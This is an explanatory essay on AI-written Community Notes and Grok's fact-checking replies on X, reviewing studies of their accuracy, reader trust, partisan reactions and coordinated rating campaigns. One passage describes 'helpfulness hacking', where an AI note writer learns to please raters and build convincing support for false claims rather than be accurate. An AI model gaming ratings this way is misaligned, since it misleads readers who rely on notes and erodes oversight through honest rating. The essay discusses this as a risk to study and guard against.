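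In 2024 Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs found that people trusted fact-checks more when these explained what was misleading about a particular post, as notes do, than when they were generic misinformation flags. This is reasonable, because an explanation, like a citation, gives readers something to check. But greater trust is useful only if the notes are right. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate, but they published that result in 2024, before X had AI note writers.

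### Asking Grok instead

An X user who doesn't want to wait for a note can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" Grok then posts its answer in the conversation, and nobody has to approve it first.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 of these exchanges from spring 2025, about 18% of which were requests to verify something. Grok typically answered within three minutes. When a post also received a published note, the note took a median of 21 hours to appear. But the typical Grok reply had only 44 views and no likes, so it mostly served the person who had asked, whereas a published note appears with the post. Only 4.9% of the posts that people asked Grok about received even a proposed note.

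In *@Grok Is This True*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI system that answers questions on X. Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Measured against that rate rather than 100%, Grok fell short by about ten percentage points. Versions of Grok that developers access directly agreed with fact-checkers more often, and newer models may do better still.

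Renault and colleagues also found that reading the chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when people knew that an answer came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Grok's name seems to add authority for some readers and remove it for others, whatever the answer says. Community Notes has an advantage because a note can't appear until people from both sides have approved it.

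Grok is least dependable during breaking news, when people most want quick answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined its answers in the first days of the war. Chopra's *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that some were inaccurate and some contradicted each other. A person who asks only once can't notice the contradiction.

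An older experiment suggests that even admitting doubt can mislead people. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 20 true and 20 false headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the false headlines but only three of the true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the rest. People became less likely to believe the true headlines it had called false, and more likely to believe the false ones it was unsure about. The second finding is weak evidence because it rests on two headlines, but a reader who expects a fact-checker to catch lies might take "I can't confirm this" to mean that nothing is wrong.

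### Polished notes and accurate notes

An AI writer that learns from ratings may learn to please raters instead of getting things right. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and warn that it could worsen as models get better at assembling convincing evidence for false claims. The Community Writer is clearly at risk because it uses past ratings to choose posts, write notes and decide which to submit or delete.

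Fluent wording probably doesn't explain why raters liked Li and Bakker's AI notes, though it can make false claims more persuasive, as in the experiments on conversational chatbots. The AI notes were longer than the human notes and harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level compared with a seventh-grade one. Raters praised their sources and neutral language. The AI notes did cite outlets with better reputations for accuracy, while human writers often cited other posts on X.

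Raters called the AI notes biased or argumentative less often than the human ones (15.4% compared with 22.3%), but called them incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%). So the clearest advantages were in tone and sourcing, which a model can improve without making its claims more accurate. None of the three comparisons independently checked whether the notes were true. Specialists could do this by reviewing a few hundred published notes without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote them, which would be more informative than collecting many more ratings.

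Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI system criticise a note and another defend it. This could expose a source that doesn't support the claim, although raters would then rely partly on AI to check AI-written notes.

### Agreement and truth

A note can win approval from both sides and still be wrong. Requiring agreement works well against errors that one side has a motive to notice, such as a slanted account of a protest, but much less well against errors that neither side notices. For example, the note about the 18-hour limit leaves out the exception for people who recently left a job, and raters who favour the allowance could miss this as easily as those who oppose it.

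A true note can also fail if one side rejects the fact it states. Stray's equal-approval standard has the same weakness. A filter in X's software holds back notes whose approval comes mainly from one side, even if most raters found them helpful. Readers then don't see the correction, though holding it back isn't false balance.

Organised groups can exploit the rule. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful after it refuted the owner's false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note had already been rated helpful, but lost that status after about a day. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another.

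There are good reasons to prefer this system to secret decisions by a company. Somebody has to decide which corrections appear, and large parts of the public don't trust professional fact-checkers or the platform to do it. Anyone can also download the notes and ratings and run the scoring software, which is how outside researchers compared AI and human notes. But agreement among raters doesn't prove that a note is true. A published note is good evidence that people on both sides found it fair, and somewhat weaker evidence that it is correct. Readers can infer almost nothing about a post from the absence of a note, since more than 70% of proposed notes, whether by people or AI, never receive a verdict.

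### The official look of a published note

Notes look the same whoever wrote them, and most readers see only the finished text, so they may reasonably take a note for X's own ruling. X has traditionally introduced notes with the words "Readers added context", which makes clear that the note doesn't come from the platform. But when SpaceXAI's software writes half of the published notes, the word "readers" describes the people who rate notes much better than it describes the software that writes them.

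The pseudonyms that X assigns to contributors can lead readers to mistake an AI system for a human volunteer. In November 2025, the most prolific contributor was "Zesty Walnut Grackle", which Mantzarlis (2025) identified as an AI system in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*.

X could put the information in the note itself, for example "Written by SpaceXAI's software. Rated helpful by 60 volunteers who often disagree." Readers would then know that 60 people had approved the note but had not necessarily researched it. Some readers might trust it less. About 5% of volunteers' suggestions on Grok's drafts were objections to using AI at all. But the raters in Li and Bakker's study could see the AI label and still rated AI-written notes slightly higher on average, so X may have little to lose by showing the label to everyone.
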